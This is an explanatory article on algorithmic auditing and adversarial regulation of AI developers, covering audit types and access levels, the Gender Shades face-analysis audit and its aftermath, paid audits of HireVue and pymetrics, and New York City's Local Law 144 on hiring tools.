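# Algorithmic audits and adversarial regulation of AI developers

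## What audits and adversarial regulation are

An algorithmic audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds it, against a stated standard. The auditor collects evidence and reports a conclusion. Companies audit their own products, consultancies conduct audits for a fee, and journalists and academics conduct them without being invited. Adversarial regulation is government oversight in which a public body can compel evidence, test a company's claims without its consent and impose penalties. Proposals to make AI developers answer for their products often combine the two.

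The word "audit" comes from the Latin for a hearing. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023), a review of the field, dates the modern practice to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts. Safety audits developed separately, in response to the dangerous workplaces of the Industrial Revolution and the unions that demanded better conditions. Social scientists also use "audit" to mean a field experiment, often one designed to detect discrimination. In a well-known example, researchers answered job advertisements with similar invented résumés and varied only the names. The résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks.

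AI auditing grew out of all of these, and much of the disagreement about it seems to come from people having different ones in mind. Financial auditors work with the company's agreement, and according to one account that Mökander cites, their main function is to produce comfort. The résumé researchers wanted to expose something and didn't ask employers for permission.

### Audits and their neighbours

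*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation that runs it. Running a face recognition program on ten thousand photographs and counting its mistakes is an evaluation. It becomes part of an audit when somebody compares the result with a legal limit or the company's advertised accuracy and states whether the program meets it.

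An impact assessment is broader and looser than an audit. Its writers try to work out how a system might affect people, including in ways no standard covers. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) notes that the organisation deploying the system normally writes the assessment itself. Certification is narrower. An assessor attests that a product or company meets a standard, and buyers or regulators then rely on the certificate. An audit can supply the evidence for a certificate, but it can also end in a list of faults and no certificate.

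Most checks that governments ask for are not independent. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers 136 legal and policy provisions, of which ninety provide for self-assessment and only thirty allow assessment by an independent third party (some allow either). Researchers also use the word "audit" loosely. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 on audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together. They compared these with aerospace certification, which requires outside auditors, a traceable process that follows a written standard, and evidence gathered at the level where the fault would occur. The AI work had large gaps on such points, and nearly two-thirds of the documents proposed an approach rather than applying an existing one.

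Some researchers would rather not use the word "audit". *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) favours "assurance" because "audit" sounds retrospective and punitive. That preference is reasonable, but "assurance" has another, more valuable meaning. Brundage and colleagues, following financial auditing, use it for the degree of confidence an audit's conclusion justifies, given what the auditor was able to check.

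### Who audits, and what they can see

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), a survey of the people and firms in the field, sorts audits by the auditor's relation to the company being audited. In a first-party audit, the company audits itself. Amazon, for example, abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. In a second-party audit, the company hires a contractor, as the hiring software firm HireVue did with the consultancy ORCAA. A third-party auditor has no contract with the company. For example, the newsroom ProPublica analysed a commercial score for predicting reoffending and showed that it falsely flagged Black defendants more often than white ones.

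*Outsider Oversight*, by Raji and colleagues, defines a third party differently, as an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically to do the audit. Its example is the non-profit that Facebook engaged to assess the company's effect on human rights in Myanmar. Under the survey's definition, that is a second-party audit because Facebook engaged the auditor. Under the *Outsider Oversight* definition, ProPublica's work is not strictly an audit. So a company can truthfully call a check it paid for "third-party". The stricter sense, which requires independence from the auditee, is more informative, but it still helps to know who chose the auditor, who paid and who could publish.

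Access varies as much as independence does. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, separate these kinds:

- Black-box access lets the auditor put inputs into a system and study what comes out. Sending photographs to a face recognition service and counting its errors takes nothing more.
- White-box access opens up the system's internal workings, such as the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and allows further training. An auditor might retrain a chatbot slightly to see whether a dangerous ability that lay dormant comes back.
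- Outside-the-box access covers the documents, data and people around the system. An auditor might check where a company got its training photographs.

Casper and colleagues also describe grey-box access, which exposes some of a model's internals. More access of one kind does not provide the other kinds. For example, someone with all of the model's weights still cannot inspect its training data. People disagree about how much access is enough.

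### From a finding to a consequence

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) defines accountability as being responsible or answerable for a system, its behaviour and its potential impacts. An audit alone does not make a developer answerable, because the developer must explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences.

Suppose a city buys face recognition software. To audit it, someone must first set a standard, such as a maximum difference of two percentage points in error rates between any two groups of people. The auditor then needs access to the software, and must run a test that measures the right thing and compare the result with the standard. The report must reach someone the company does not control, and the company must be required to respond by repairing, withdrawing or defending the product. Finally, someone has to follow up to check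 what the company did.

The process fails if any step fails. If nobody sets the limit, for example, there is no basis for judging whether a five-point gap is too large. If the report is shelved, the city goes on using the software. Even if each of the seven steps worked nine times in ten, independently of the rest, all seven would work only 48% of the time (0.9 to the seventh power). This figure is only an illustration, because real steps are not independent. A company that refuses access will probably fight publication as well.

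A survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues suggests where the audit process breaks down. Of its 152 respondents, 56 had worked on an audit. Only 7% of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. No first-party auditor reported lacking necessary access to data or technical details, compared with 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors. When the survey asked 43 auditors for a link to their process, seven supplied documentation and four supplied results. Of 43 auditors, 28 got no commitment from the auditee to fix problems within a set time, and 80% had recommended changes that the auditee never made. The samples are small, with only eleven third-party auditors. Most respondents were in the United States, and the survey predates most current AI law. Still, sampling probably doesn't explain how often auditees failed to act on audit reports.

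Other steps fail in less obvious ways. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested commercial face recognition regularly for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. According to *Outsider Oversight*, it therefore missed that some products misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. The institute had a standard, access to the products and a way to report results, but its tests measured the wrong thing. Judgement can also fail without a threshold. Raji and colleagues note in their 2020 paper that engineers will want to know how close to equal is close enough, but they give no number. On follow-up, Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They want findings to expire when the assumptions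 behind them stop holding.

When companies have no duty to respond to an audit, publicity can sometimes push them to act. Cathy O'Neil, who runs ORCAA, said of auditors' leverage, "right now, we only have reputational risk. Sometimes." In the survey, 89% of respondents agreed that companies do not act on ethical problems with AI unless they face public pressure.

### What a company's own audit contains

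*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* describes in detail how a first-party audit could work, using a framework called SMACTR after its five stages. Most of the paper's authors worked at Google. They apply the framework to two fictional clients of a fictional consultancy. One client wants a smile detector that triggers the camera in a photo booth.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents | The photo booth |
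|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish the product's purpose and the principles it should meet | Ethical review; social impact assessment | The likely harm is an annoyed or excluded customer |
| Mapping | Record who built what, interview staff, begin listing ways to fail | Stakeholder map; field study | Failures fall on people who smile differently, including some autistic people |
| Artifact collection | Gather the development records, or write the missing ones | Checklist; factsheets on model and data | 77.8% of the people in the training photographs are 45 or younger |
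| Testing | Try to make the system fail; rate risks by likelihood and severity | Test results; risk chart | The detector works worse for some under-represented groups |
| Reflection | Compare results with the principles and plan repairs | Mitigation plan; design history; summary report | Retrain on more varied pictures; leave the trigger off unless the customer opts in |

The list of possible failures comes from aerospace, where engineers write down each foreseeable failure in a design and its effects, then decide which to deal with first. The design history comes from medical devices and is meant to let a later reader reconstruct why the team made each decision.

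The second client wants software to screen reports of child abuse. A false alarm can separate a family and a missed case can lead to a child's death, so according to the paper, the right outcome may be to cancel the project. The main advantage of an internal audit is that insiders can see unfinished models and training data and act before launch, whereas outsiders usually arrive after a product has affected people.

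Outsiders cannot rely on such an audit alone, and much of the reason is given in the framework itself. Internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and the audit can become reputation management. The company also writes the principles it is audited against and chooses which systems to audit, a choice the framework leaves open. The findings go mainly to its own managers. Measured against the seven steps, a first-party audit is strong on access and testing but weak on nearly everything that would make the company accountable to others.

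A company can also end its own scrutiny when it likes by removing the people who do it. *Outsider Oversight*, by Raji and colleagues, reports that Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models. The AI Now Institute, a research group sceptical of audits as a main policy, noted in 2023 that Twitter's AI ethics team dissolved after Elon Musk took over the company and that Microsoft had laid off its AI ethics and society team. These episodes are not evidence that the teams' audits were bad.

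A narrow audit can leave the public worse informed. Audit-washing is the use of a narrow or weak audit to make a system look better vetted than it is. The face recognition company Clearview AI claimed to be 100% accurate across all demographic groups under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The serious complaints against Clearview, as *Outsider Oversight* points out, were about how it had obtained images of people's faces, which an accuracy score does not address.

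### Confrontation and cooperation

Scholars of regulation have argued for decades about how an agency should treat the companies it oversees. In the confrontational style, inspectors look for violations and punish them to deter both the violator and others from breaking the rules. In the cooperative style, officials advise, negotiate and persuade, and seldom punish.

The case for confrontation rests on incentives, since a developer profits from releasing a product and also decides whether it is safe enough to release. Several people whom Costanza-Chock and colleagues interviewed described companies that preferred not to look for bias in their own systems, because their lawyers wanted to be able to deny knowing about it. A company benefits from that ignorance if officials accept its account, but not if they can inspect the system themselves and fine the company for what they find. Paddock,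 writing about environmental law in *Beyond Deterrence*, calls programmes that punish violators and deter others essential to any successful regulatory system.

One argument for cooperation is that the company's staff know where the problems are, while the regulator mostly does not. Mökander observes that safety auditors depend on the auditee's active cooperation and often struggle to get evidence. If every fault an engineer writes down can lead to a fine, engineers may write down fewer faults, and the interviews about nervous lawyers support both this worry and the opposite one. Paddock, despite the emphasis on punishment, adds that regulation alone cannot produce the changes in behaviour needed for a sustainable environment.

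In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite argue that regulators should combine persuasion with sanctions rather than choose between them. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* calls their model arguably the most influential recent model of enforcement. Its best-known part is the enforcement pyramid, which the paper describes as a ladder of sanctions. The regulator always starts at the broad base by appealing to the company's sense of responsibility, and uses coercion only as a last resort. Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, applies the pyramid to tax offices. If persuasion and education fail, the tax office takes steadily more intrusive steps until it gets the response it wants. For an AI developer, the steps might be a letter with questions, a formal warning, an order to hand over documents, a fine and a ban on sale.

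Most cases should be resolved well below the top of the enforcement pyramid. On Braithwaite's account, taxpayers generally comply with persuasion, knowing that the authority can coerce them. It therefore makes more sense to define adversarial regulation by an agency's powers, such as the power to demand internal test results, than by how courteous or belligerent it is. Ayres and Braithwaite found that American business regulation was often ineffective even though its tone was more adversarial than elsewhere.

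The evidence for the pyramid is suggestive but not conclusive. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (2)* (2020) quotes Braithwaite's explanation for its influence, which is that punishment and persuasion each sometimes work and sometimes backfire. Braithwaite's page on *responsive regulation* lists studies in its favour, though this is a proponent's selection. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, suggests that it succeeded because it gave officials a theoretical endorsement of the professional autonomy they already wanted.

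A regulator can only decide whether to escalate if it can tell whether the company has changed its behavior, and an official cannot confirm that an AI developer has fixed a model just by reading its promise to do so. The regulator therefore needs audits or something like them. Few auditors can make a company respond, so they also need the regulator's support. Escalation takes time, which makes starting gently riskier when a new model can do serious harm before the regulator sends a second warning.

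### The proposal and the doubts about it

Proponents of algorithmic audits and adversarial regulation want AI developers to undergo extensive audits and face a regulator that checks their claims instead of trusting them. Some versions of this proposal are stronger than others. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) argues that governments should mandate audits and professional auditors should carry them out. Brundage and colleagues focus on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, and want private auditors to examine the whole organisation as well as its products. Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed people who work in or around auditing, who are not a neutral group, and found that 95% wanted the law to require audits, with 42% favouring this for all AI systems and 53% only for high-stakes ones.

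Auditors may have no definite standard to audit against. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, find no technical consensus on how to turn values such as fairness or trustworthiness into standards. O'Neil, who audits algorithms for a living, has said she would never audit Facebook because the harms are too diffuse for any simple template. The AI Now Institute contrasts such broad audits with inspections in which regulators look for a specific violation, which on this view may reveal more. Australia's competition authority, for example, carried out such an inspection when it examined the ranking algorithm of the travel site Trivago.

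Another objection is that the remedy may not fit the harm. Guha and colleagues argue that if the fear is that chatbots could help someone make a biological weapon, controls on laboratories and suppliers of materials might do more than controls on models. Part of their case was that Wikipedia offered much the same pointers as chatbots in 2024. Models have improved enormously since, so that comparison is dated, but auditing a model still doesn't secure a laboratory. AI Now makes a more political version of the objection, arguing that companies can absorb audits as a cost of doing business and that the effort spent on audits displaces outright prohibitions. It quotes two critics who ask, "even if a system executes its task perfectly, would it be just?"

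AI Now argues that audits place the main responsibility for holding companies to account on those with the fewest resources. A journalist in the 2022 survey described using automated scraping to collect data while facing possible prosecution under US computer crime law. An adversarial regulator would relieve some of this burden because it could demand the data that the journalist has to scrape, but it would need staff to do so. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill before the US Congress in 2022, provided for 75 new staff at the Federal Trade Commission, which was to enforce it.

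## Gender Shades: an outside audit of face analysis software

Joy Buolamwini came to the subject more or less by accident while she was a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, working on a device that used a commercial face analysis program to follow its user's movements. According to MIT News, the program worked so unreliably on darker-skinned people that the team had a lighter-skinned member demonstrate the device in public. Buolamwini, who is Black, then tried photographs of herself on several commercial programs. Some failed to detect a face, and when the programs did detect one, they consistently got her gender wrong.

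In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) turned that observation into an audit of three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. They had only black-box access, through services the companies offered to software developers, so no company had to agree to the test. The audit was not entirely external, because Gebru worked at Microsoft Research when the paper appeared and Microsoft made one of the programs. Microsoft's program did best, but its results were bad enough that favouritism seems unlikely.

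### Building the test

Buolamwini and Gebru first looked at two existing benchmarks, fixed sets of photographs that developers use to measure accuracy. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one set and 86.2% of the other. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% and 7.4%, so a program could fail on all of them and still score above 92%.

They therefore built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Parliamentarians are public figures, and government websites post their portraits under permissive licences. These six parliaments also ranked high for their share of women. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set, and no group made up more than 30.3%. The people in the portraits faced the camera in fairly even light, so the researchers expected more errors on everyday photographs.

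Gender Shades sorted people by skin type instead of race, partly because people who identify as Black in the United States have many different skin tones. A benchmark could therefore include many Black people but few with dark skin. Racial categories also differ between countries and change over time. Skin tone is also a plausible cause of error in its own right, because manufacturers often set cameras to expose lighter skin well. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers merged these into "lighter" and "darker", partly because a label based on a photograph can easily be one type off. They used two genders because the programs offered only two, a simplification they criticised themselves.

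The researchers chose Microsoft and IBM because both had large market shares and public demonstrations of their products. They added Face++, made by the Chinese company Megvii, because earlier work suggested that face recognition systems do better on the populations of the region where their developers work. They left out Google because it offered no public gender classifier. None of the three companies reported its accuracy on existing gender benchmarks, and the Face++ terms of use disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. The researchers therefore had no advertised figure or legal limit to compare their results with, so they set their own standard, which was roughly that a product should work about as well for one group as for another.

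The table gives the percentage of faces that each program put in the wrong category in April and May 2017.

| Program | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Microsoft's program had a severe problem with darker-skinned women and hardly any problem with lighter-skinned women. Microsoft could still have truthfully advertised that the program was right almost 94% of the time, and splitting the results by gender alone would have shown only a 10.7% error rate for women. The Face++ results show even more clearly why both traits need to be examined together. That program did as well on darker men as on lighter men, so nearly all its errors on darker faces were on women. Across the three programs, darker women accounted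 for between 61% and 72% of all mistakes.

Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether picture quality explained the pattern, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. They looked only at South Africa, whose parliament had good, consistent photographs and members with a wide range of skin types, and found the same pattern. Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned South African women and made no errors on the other South Africans. However, the comparison group included only about 27 lighter-skinned women.

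The audit could not establish why the programs failed. The researchers suspected that dark skin correlated with facial features or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training photographs. The companies had not disclosed their training data, and black-box access doesn't reveal it.

### The re-test

Buolamwini and Gebru told the companies about their results before they told the public, much as computer security researchers report a flaw to its maker and allow time for a repair. On 19 December 2017 they sent all three companies the paper with the company names removed. *The New York Times* reported the results, with names, on 9 February 2018. IBM released a new version of its program 66 days after the researchers wrote to the companies, Microsoft after 189 days, and Face++ after 190. IBM later said its contact with Buolamwini had informed a new database of a million face images,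 according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019).

In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the new versions (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). They also tested software from two companies the first audit had not covered, Amazon and Kairos, a small firm. The gap in the next table is the difference, in percentage points, between a program's highest and lowest error rates across the groups.

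| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | No test | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | No test | 31.4 |

The named companies' error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Their overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so the companies had not improved results for darker-skinned women by serving everyone else worse.

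This looks like good evidence that publicly naming companies leads them to change their products. In 2018, programs from Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, performed about as badly as the named companies' programs had 15 months earlier, so industry-wide progress probably doesn't explain the named companies' improvement. IBM and Microsoft also referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions.

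But this comparison needs results from before and after the first audit for both groups of companies, and nobody had run the test on Amazon or Kairos in 2017. Amazon's gap might have been 45 points then and closing quickly. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they can't say how fast the unnamed companies were improving. There were also only five companies, and they weren't randomly assigned to be named or left alone. The researchers picked Amazon because it was promoting face recognition to the police, and Kairos because its chief executive had responded publicly to the first audit. That response shows Kairos had heard the criticism, so it is a poor example of a company the audit didn't affect. Kairos was also far smaller than IBM or Microsoft and may have had less money to fix its software.

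The measure was also narrow, since a company could have tuned its program to do well on parliamentary portraits. The researchers had not handed out the photographs, but their paper described the set well enough for IBM to build a replica. IBM then reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker women, while the re-test found 16.97%. The rates differed because IBM counted only the answers to which its program assigned a confidence of at least 99%. The re-test left out any photograph in which a program found no face, although this was one of the failures that had prompted Buolamwini's research.

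The companies' own announcements are probably better evidence of the audit's influence than the comparison with Amazon and Kairos. IBM and Microsoft would be unlikely to credit an embarrassing outside paper that had played no part in their repairs, though how large a part it played is unknown. A friendly response did not predict a better result. IBM acted fastest but improved the least, while Face++ said almost nothing in English and closed nearly all of its gap.

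### Amazon's objections

Amazon, which makes the Rekognition software, attacked the re-test as soon as it became public in January 2019. Matt Wood, the general manager of AI at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, set out the company's case in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*.

Wood's best point was that the researchers had tested how well Rekognition guesses gender, which is face analysis, and not the face recognition that police use to match a face against a collection of known faces. In Rekognition, these are separate features with different underlying technology. Buolamwini replied that any system that analyses faces needs checking for harmful bias. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that Rekognition's matching was biased. In April 2019, 26 researchers published an open letter defending the auditors. Biometric Update's *Group of researchers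 calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition* reported that the signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a recent winner of the Turing Award, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division. On the distinction between analysis and recognition, DevClass quoted the letter's argument that the auditors had only "sought to highlight the need for rigorous intersectional analysis".

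Later that year, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology produced better evidence on face recognition by comparing the performance of 189 algorithms across demographic groups. It found large racial gaps in false matches, where software wrongly identifies two photographs as showing the same person. African American women regularly had the highest false match rates. Amazon was right that the audit had not measured recognition, but much of the industry's recognition software also had unequal error rates across demographic groups. It is less clear whether Rekognition did, because it ran only on Amazon's cloud and the institute could not download it for testing.

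Wood also complained that the researchers had not applied a confidence threshold. Amazon advised police to use only matches with a confidence of at least 99%. A threshold can greatly improve results, as IBM's 3.46% shows, but part of the improvement comes from discarding hard cases. IBM's program had been least confident about darker women in 2017, so a threshold would have discarded more of them than of any other group. A low error rate among the remaining cases means little unless the company also reports how many it discarded. At least one Rekognition customer did not follow Amazon's advice. Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* quotes a sheriff's office in Washington County as saying, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold".

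His remaining objection was that the researchers had used an old version, and that Amazon had made significant improvements in November 2018. He was right that the version was old, since the test dated from August, but that doesn't excuse the product Amazon was selling then. AWS reported its own test on more than 12,000 images, which found no significant difference in gender classification across six ethnic groups. That test grouped people by ethnicity rather than skin type and gave no separate figure for darker-skinned women, so it did not address the researchers' finding about them.

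### How far the audit stopped sales to the police

In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of Rekognition for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to the police until Congress passed a law regulating it. Amazon later extended its pause indefinitely.

The timing suggests that these decisions were a response to the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer, and to the nationwide protests that followed, more than to the audit. Amazon had held out against the re-test and the open letter for well over a year, but gave way within weeks of the murder, during the protests. By then more than 250 Microsoft employees had urged their chief executive to end the company's contracts with the police, according to VentureBeat's *IBM walked away from facial recognition. What about Amazon and Microsoft*. Even *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender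 Shades*, published by the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, describes the companies' commitments as following the murder and growing opposition to biometric surveillance.

Microsoft's decision to stop selling to the police is also hard to explain by error rates, because the company had cut its gap to 1.5 points two years earlier. The objection that prevailed in 2020 was to what the police might do with the technology, and making the software more accurate doesn't address that.

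Still, the audit probably helped determine what the companies gave up, even if the protests determined when they did it. Campaigners had been citing it since 2018, including Amazon shareholders who wanted the company to stop selling face recognition to the police, and then-Senator Kamala Harris, who raised it with three federal agencies. So the case against the technology was already familiar when the protests began.

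The Algorithmic Justice League notes that Microsoft announced it would retire gender classification from its face service in 2023. The group has released the programs' original answers, but it no longer distributes the parliamentary photographs because European data protection law now covers many of them. As a result, nobody can now obtain the original set to repeat the test on a current product.

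The repairs had drawbacks too. IBM filled its new face database with pictures that people had posted on the photo site Flickr, without asking their permission to use them to train face recognition. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) warn that an audit of face software can harm the people it is meant to protect. An audit that scores companies on how well their programs analyze dark-skinned faces gives them a reason to collect more pictures of dark-skinned people.

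### What uninvited auditors risk

People who test a product without permission may break the company's terms of service, and the company can then close their accounts or sue them. In the United States, they may also face liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against unauthorised access to computers. And the company can attack their work in public, with far more resources than a graduate student has.

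Buolamwini and Gebru limited these risks by acting as an ordinary software developer would. This works only when a company sells to almost anyone, so outsiders cannot use it to test a supplier that deals only with police forces. A company that dislikes being tested can also close the account.

American courts and prosecutors have become somewhat more lenient toward such research. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fake profiles on job sites to look for discrimination, and a federal court held that breaking a website's terms of service is not alone a crime under the act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court limited part of the act to people who enter areas of a computer that are off limits to them, but did not decide whether a written policy alone can put an area off limits. In 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for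 good-faith security research, but a test for racial bias may not count. Companies can also still sue for breach of contract.

Researchers have therefore asked for safe harbours, which are promises not to punish research that follows stated rules. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues treat legal immunity and the right of access as parts of an audit system's design. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from large online platforms, but its access rules would not have helped anyone test a face classifier.

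### Which audits lead to anything

*Gender Shades* had unusually visible effects. In *The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and looked at audits by journalists, campaigners, law firms, consultancies, companies and government bodies. They found that only some audits lead to accountability, and that academic audits often have no clear effect. Many academics do not seem to be aiming for one. Among studies of particular products, models or algorithms, 32.5% of abstracts mention some form of "bias" and only 14% mention "accountability".

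Journalists had the most success. Their investigations contributed to a US Justice Department settlement that required Facebook to stop using a special audience tool for housing advertisements. They also helped to end the use of a liver transplant algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients. Campaigners and their lawyers had successes too. The British group Foxglove helped to overturn school-leavers' exam grades set by an algorithm, and the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against algorithmic welfare cuts for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho.

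Successful auditors tended to name a specific target and say what it should do. They also worked on the stages before and after the measurement, such as learning from affected people what was going wrong and getting the results to reporters, regulators or courts. Several had legal powers, including the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. Birhane and colleagues found that the type of auditor and the timing mattered less than the audit's goals, its target and how the auditors communicated the results.

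The ranking of journalists above academics is somewhat suspect. The researchers searched systematically for academic papers, which brings in many that nobody noticed, but for journalism they examined two of the most prominent outlets, ProPublica and The Markup. A systematic search of newspapers would surely have turned up plenty of investigations that changed nothing. They also counted effects generously, including media coverage, and had no way to tell what would have happened without the audits. The advice to be specific is more convincing, because it fits what happened with face analysis. A company can ignore a general complaint about biased AI much more easily than a published figure that names it and appears next to a competitor's better one.

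## Hiring software: commissioned audits and New York City's bias-audit law

Starting around 2020, some makers of hiring software asked for audits, unlike the companies in *Gender Shades*. Employers use such software to sort résumés, score recorded interviews, or predict from questionnaires and games who will do well in a job. The vendors all claim that their models are unbiased, and employers find it hard to tell them apart on this point, according to *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, an analysis from the Washington think tank Brookings. A favourable audit can therefore help sell the product.

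### Two audits that vendors paid for

HireVue hired ORCAA, Cathy O'Neil's consultancy, to audit one of its assessments of job candidates. According to Brookings, ORCAA read HireVue's documentation and concluded that the assessment met a legal standard for non-discrimination. It did not analyse HireVue's data or test its models. For the rest of the audit, ORCAA talked with HireVue staff and outside stakeholders about how the company could improve its tools.

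ORCAA acknowledged in its report that the assessment did not represent HireVue's models in general, and that the audit had left out the types of model most likely to be biased. But according to Brookings, HireVue misrepresented the audit in a press release. HireVue also required people to accept a nondisclosure agreement before reading the report, so anyone who checked the press release against it could not disclose what they had read.

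This looks like audit-washing, though the fault lies more with how HireVue used the audit than with ORCAA, which had stated the audit's limits. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that a poor audit can excuse the harms it is supposed to reduce. Brookings acknowledges that the exercise was slightly more open than a purely private review and may have led to improvements. Amazon, by contrast, never announced what it had found about its own hiring algorithm, and the public learned of it a few years later from a Reuters reporter.

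The start-up pymetrics gave its auditors far more to examine. An employer that buys its service typically asks 50 to 100 of its best performers in a role to play twelve games based on psychological experiments. The software learns how their play differs from other people's, then scores applicants by how closely they resemble the high performers. Before a model goes live, pymetrics runs it on a test group, usually of more than 10,000 past players who have stated their sex and race. Every group's pass rate must be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. US enforcement agencies use this four-fifths rule as a rough test for possible discrimination in hiring.

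A team from Northeastern University audited this process in the summer of 2020. The team examined the source code, internal manuals, the records of seven client projects and the full data from one of those projects (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*). They did not tell pymetrics which tests they planned to run.

The auditors found that the code did what pymetrics claimed. It applied the four-fifths rule correctly and did not use sex or race as an input when training a model. The auditors also acted as a dishonest client and fed in manipulated data, such as a client might produce by having one employee play the games fifty times, but they could not get a biased model past the checks. However, the software did not stop a pymetrics data scientist from skipping the bias test and uploading a model. To prevent that, the company relied on a checklist of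 more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

pymetrics paid for the audit. Wilson and colleagues had thought about working for nothing, but they worried that this would shut out auditors without other income and exploit the graduate students on the team. They took the money as a grant to the university and received all of it before they delivered their findings. The contract, which is available on Wilson's page *Algorithm Audits*, let them publish unfavourable results. They agreed to give pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem first, and to keep its code, data and internal manuals confidential.

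| | HireVue | pymetrics |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | ORCAA, a consultancy | Northeastern University researchers |
| Scope | One assessment | The standard process for building game-based models |
| Access | Documents and conversations | Source code, documents, data and staff |
| Standard | A legal bar for non-discrimination | The four-fifths rule, which pymetrics chose |
| Publication | Report under a nondisclosure agreement | Research paper and a lightly redacted report |

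Critics could accuse pymetrics of audit-washing too. Before the work began, the auditors agreed not to question the company's choice of the four-fifths rule and not to check combinations of race and sex, such as Black women. They also did not examine whether the games predict job performance, which they considered outside their expertise as computer scientists. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics. Wilson and colleagues reply that US regulators had proposed the rule, that pymetrics staff did not alter the audit's methods or results, and that the paper lists what the audit left out. That answers any charge of concealment, but the audit was still narrow. In a white paper on its approach to bias, pymetrics (2023) compares an AI audit to the safety tests of a new car. Car buyers might expect those tests to cover something as basic as the brakes, but this audit did not check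 whether the product picks good employees.

Brookings points out that academics with other income did the more thorough audit, while a firm that depends on its clients did the less thorough one. With only two cases, the clients may equally explain the difference, since pymetrics agreed to open its code.

### What Local Law 144 requires

In late 2021 New York City passed Local Law 144, which made bias audits compulsory for many employers. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require such audits of commercial algorithms. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and, after two delays, began enforcing them on 5 July 2023.

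The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people for jobs based in the city, including remote jobs that report to an office there. Such a tool uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, and it must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the DCWP's rules, a tool does this only if the employer

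- relies on its score or ranking alone,
- gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or
- uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, such as a manager's judgement.

A company that bases its hiring decisions 40% on a program's score and 60% on an interview doesn't need an audit, but a company that uses the same program and reverses the weights does need one. The program's vendor has no duties in either case, mainly because the city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere.

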